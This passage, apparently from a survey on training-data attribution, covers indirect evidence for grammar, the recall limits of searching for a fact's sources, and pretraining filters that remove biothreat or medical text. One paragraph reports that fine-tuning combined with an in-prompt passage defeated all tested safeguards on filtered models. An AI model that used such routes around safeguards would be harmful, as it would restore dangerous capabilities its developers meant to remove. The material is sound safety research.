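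*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026) measures this effect for 15 grammatical constructions. The researchers trained small models (67 million parameters) on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each construction, they used hand-written rules to set aside the direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the construction. They treated the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence. To check that these sentences mattered, they removed different groups of sentences and retrained from scratch with the same initial weights and data order, producing 270 retrained models.

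Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, for every construction and all five sets of initial weights. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3.

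For the five constructions with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 sentences of indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 random sentences of direct evidence. Direct evidence made up at most 34% of the top 60,000 for any construction, and the median was under 6%. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 also did less damage, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

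The indirect evidence tended to share part of the construction's structure. In one construction, a reflexive pronoun must agree with its subject even when a clause separates them, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". A sentence about television presenters who "portray themselves" has no such clause, but a model can still learn from it that "themselves" goes with a plural subject. The model can combine this with what it learned about clauses from other sentences to handle a construction it has never seen.

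Some caution is warranted because the largest drops were mostly for constructions that the models had barely learned, and nobody read a sample of the indirect evidence to check whether the rules had let direct examples through. The results also concern grammar, and nearly every sentence in a corpus provides some evidence about grammar. Narrower skills may depend more on explicit examples, as arithmetic did in the models of Lee and colleagues.

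### Missed sources and false alarms

Precision is the share of flagged documents that taught the model something, and recall is the share of all such documents that the search flags. Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision. Chang and colleagues' search found at least one supporting passage for 51.5% of facts, but that figure doesn't show how many other supporting passages it missed.

A claim of absence depends on recall, the share of real sources that a search finds. Suppose a corpus of one million documents contains 40 that teach a certain fact, and a search flags 100 documents, of which 20 are real sources. Precision is 20% and recall is 50%. The 80 false alarms waste some of a reviewer's time and perhaps lead to the removal of some harmless text, but the 20 missed sources stay in the training data.

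Suppose also that a model learns the fact if it sees at least ten of these documents. With 20 left, the retrained model learns it again, even though half the sources were removed. Recall would have to be above 75% to prevent this, or above 99% for a fact with 1,000 sources.

A reviewer can measure precision by reading the flagged documents, but not recall. Checking a random sample of the other documents doesn't help much either, because a sample of 10,000 would have only about an 18% chance of including any of the 20 missed sources.

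A second search gives a better estimate. Suppose the influence search found 20 real sources, and a keyword search finds 24, including 12 of those 20. The keyword search has then found 60% of the sources from the influence search. If it also found 60% of the rest, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. This works only if the two searches miss documents for unrelated reasons. If neither can find sources in Portuguese, the estimate will be too low.

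If a search finds no training documents that contain a fact, it is unlikely that many do, but the search can't rule out one or two. Suppose each document that contains the fact has an independent 50% chance of being flagged. The search will then miss all of them half the time when there is one, and 3% of the time when there are five.

### Filtering hazardous material before training

Experiments that remove a whole subject from the data before training give the most direct evidence of how its absence affects a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They used another language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. Their strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed more than 8% of the training documents.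 They deliberately accepted many false alarms to miss fewer documents about biological threats.

When the test scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats, and their general knowledge showed no clear decline. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted learning the material. Safeguards that they had added to finished models failed more than ten times sooner. The filtered models' resistance is good evidence that the knowledge was largely absent, because hidden knowledge usually comes back after a little fine-tuning.

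The filtered models could still use the information when a passage in the prompt contained it. Fine-tuning combined with such a passage defeated every safeguard the researchers tested. They stopped adding training to the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on the original multiple-choice test, so it was not an expert either.

Filtering worked here, whereas facts and grammar survived the removal of explicit statements. One likely reason is that the filter removed most of the text on the subject, including much of the indirect evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. They don't expect filtering to work as well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

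Rathi and Radford tried a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases but keeps the rest of the document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. With this filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Models trained with either filter scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

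When Rathi and Radford swapped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made an accurate filter much less effective. Setting the filter to remove more text made up for this but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a case similar to the invented corpus above, and notes that filtering fails when developers find only half of the harmful samples.

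*DETER* (late 2026) used the same classifier to select training data and to choose some of the test texts, and warns that the two may share blind spots. If the classifier fails to recognise some kind of medical text, that text will be in the training data but missing from the test, so the test will understate the model's medical knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (late 2026) concludes that, for the models it covers, the effect of filtering can be reversed with relatively few resources. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found may therefore not extend to other kinds of model.

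All of these filters look for text about a subject. Rathi and Radford point out that such text is only a proxy for text that gives a model an ability, because some documents contribute to an ability without mentioning it. They propose using influence estimates to choose what to remove, but did not test this.

### Using attribution to find leads

Influence estimates are much better suited to choosing which documents to review. A reviewer can read a few hundred documents but not a few hundred million, so a ranking is useful even if most of the top documents are irrelevant. The reviewer can discard those after reading them, and one relevant document may lead to a whole website or type of document that nobody had thought to check.

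Influence estimates also help when the source and the probe use different words. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test that consistently alters facts in the training data so that shared words no longer identify the source. In this test, attribution methods outperformed BM25, a keyword search method. Removing the documents that the attribution methods identified and retraining the model changed its factual predictions more than other removals did.

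Attribution can also explain mistakes. Chang and colleagues searched for the passages behind their model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. In 28.5% of cases, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, often because the question had more than one right answer. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, and the top passage described a Victoria Park in London. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, and that the documents that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

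An auditor can use influence estimates to decide what to filter out of the training data. For example, someone who wanted to remove a model's ability to calculate slopes would know from Ruis and colleagues' results to look at programming code as well as mathematics textbooks. The auditor could then write a filter for everything that explains the method, apply it to the whole corpus, and test a model trained on the rest. The filter would also remove explanations that the influence search had ranked too low for anyone to read.
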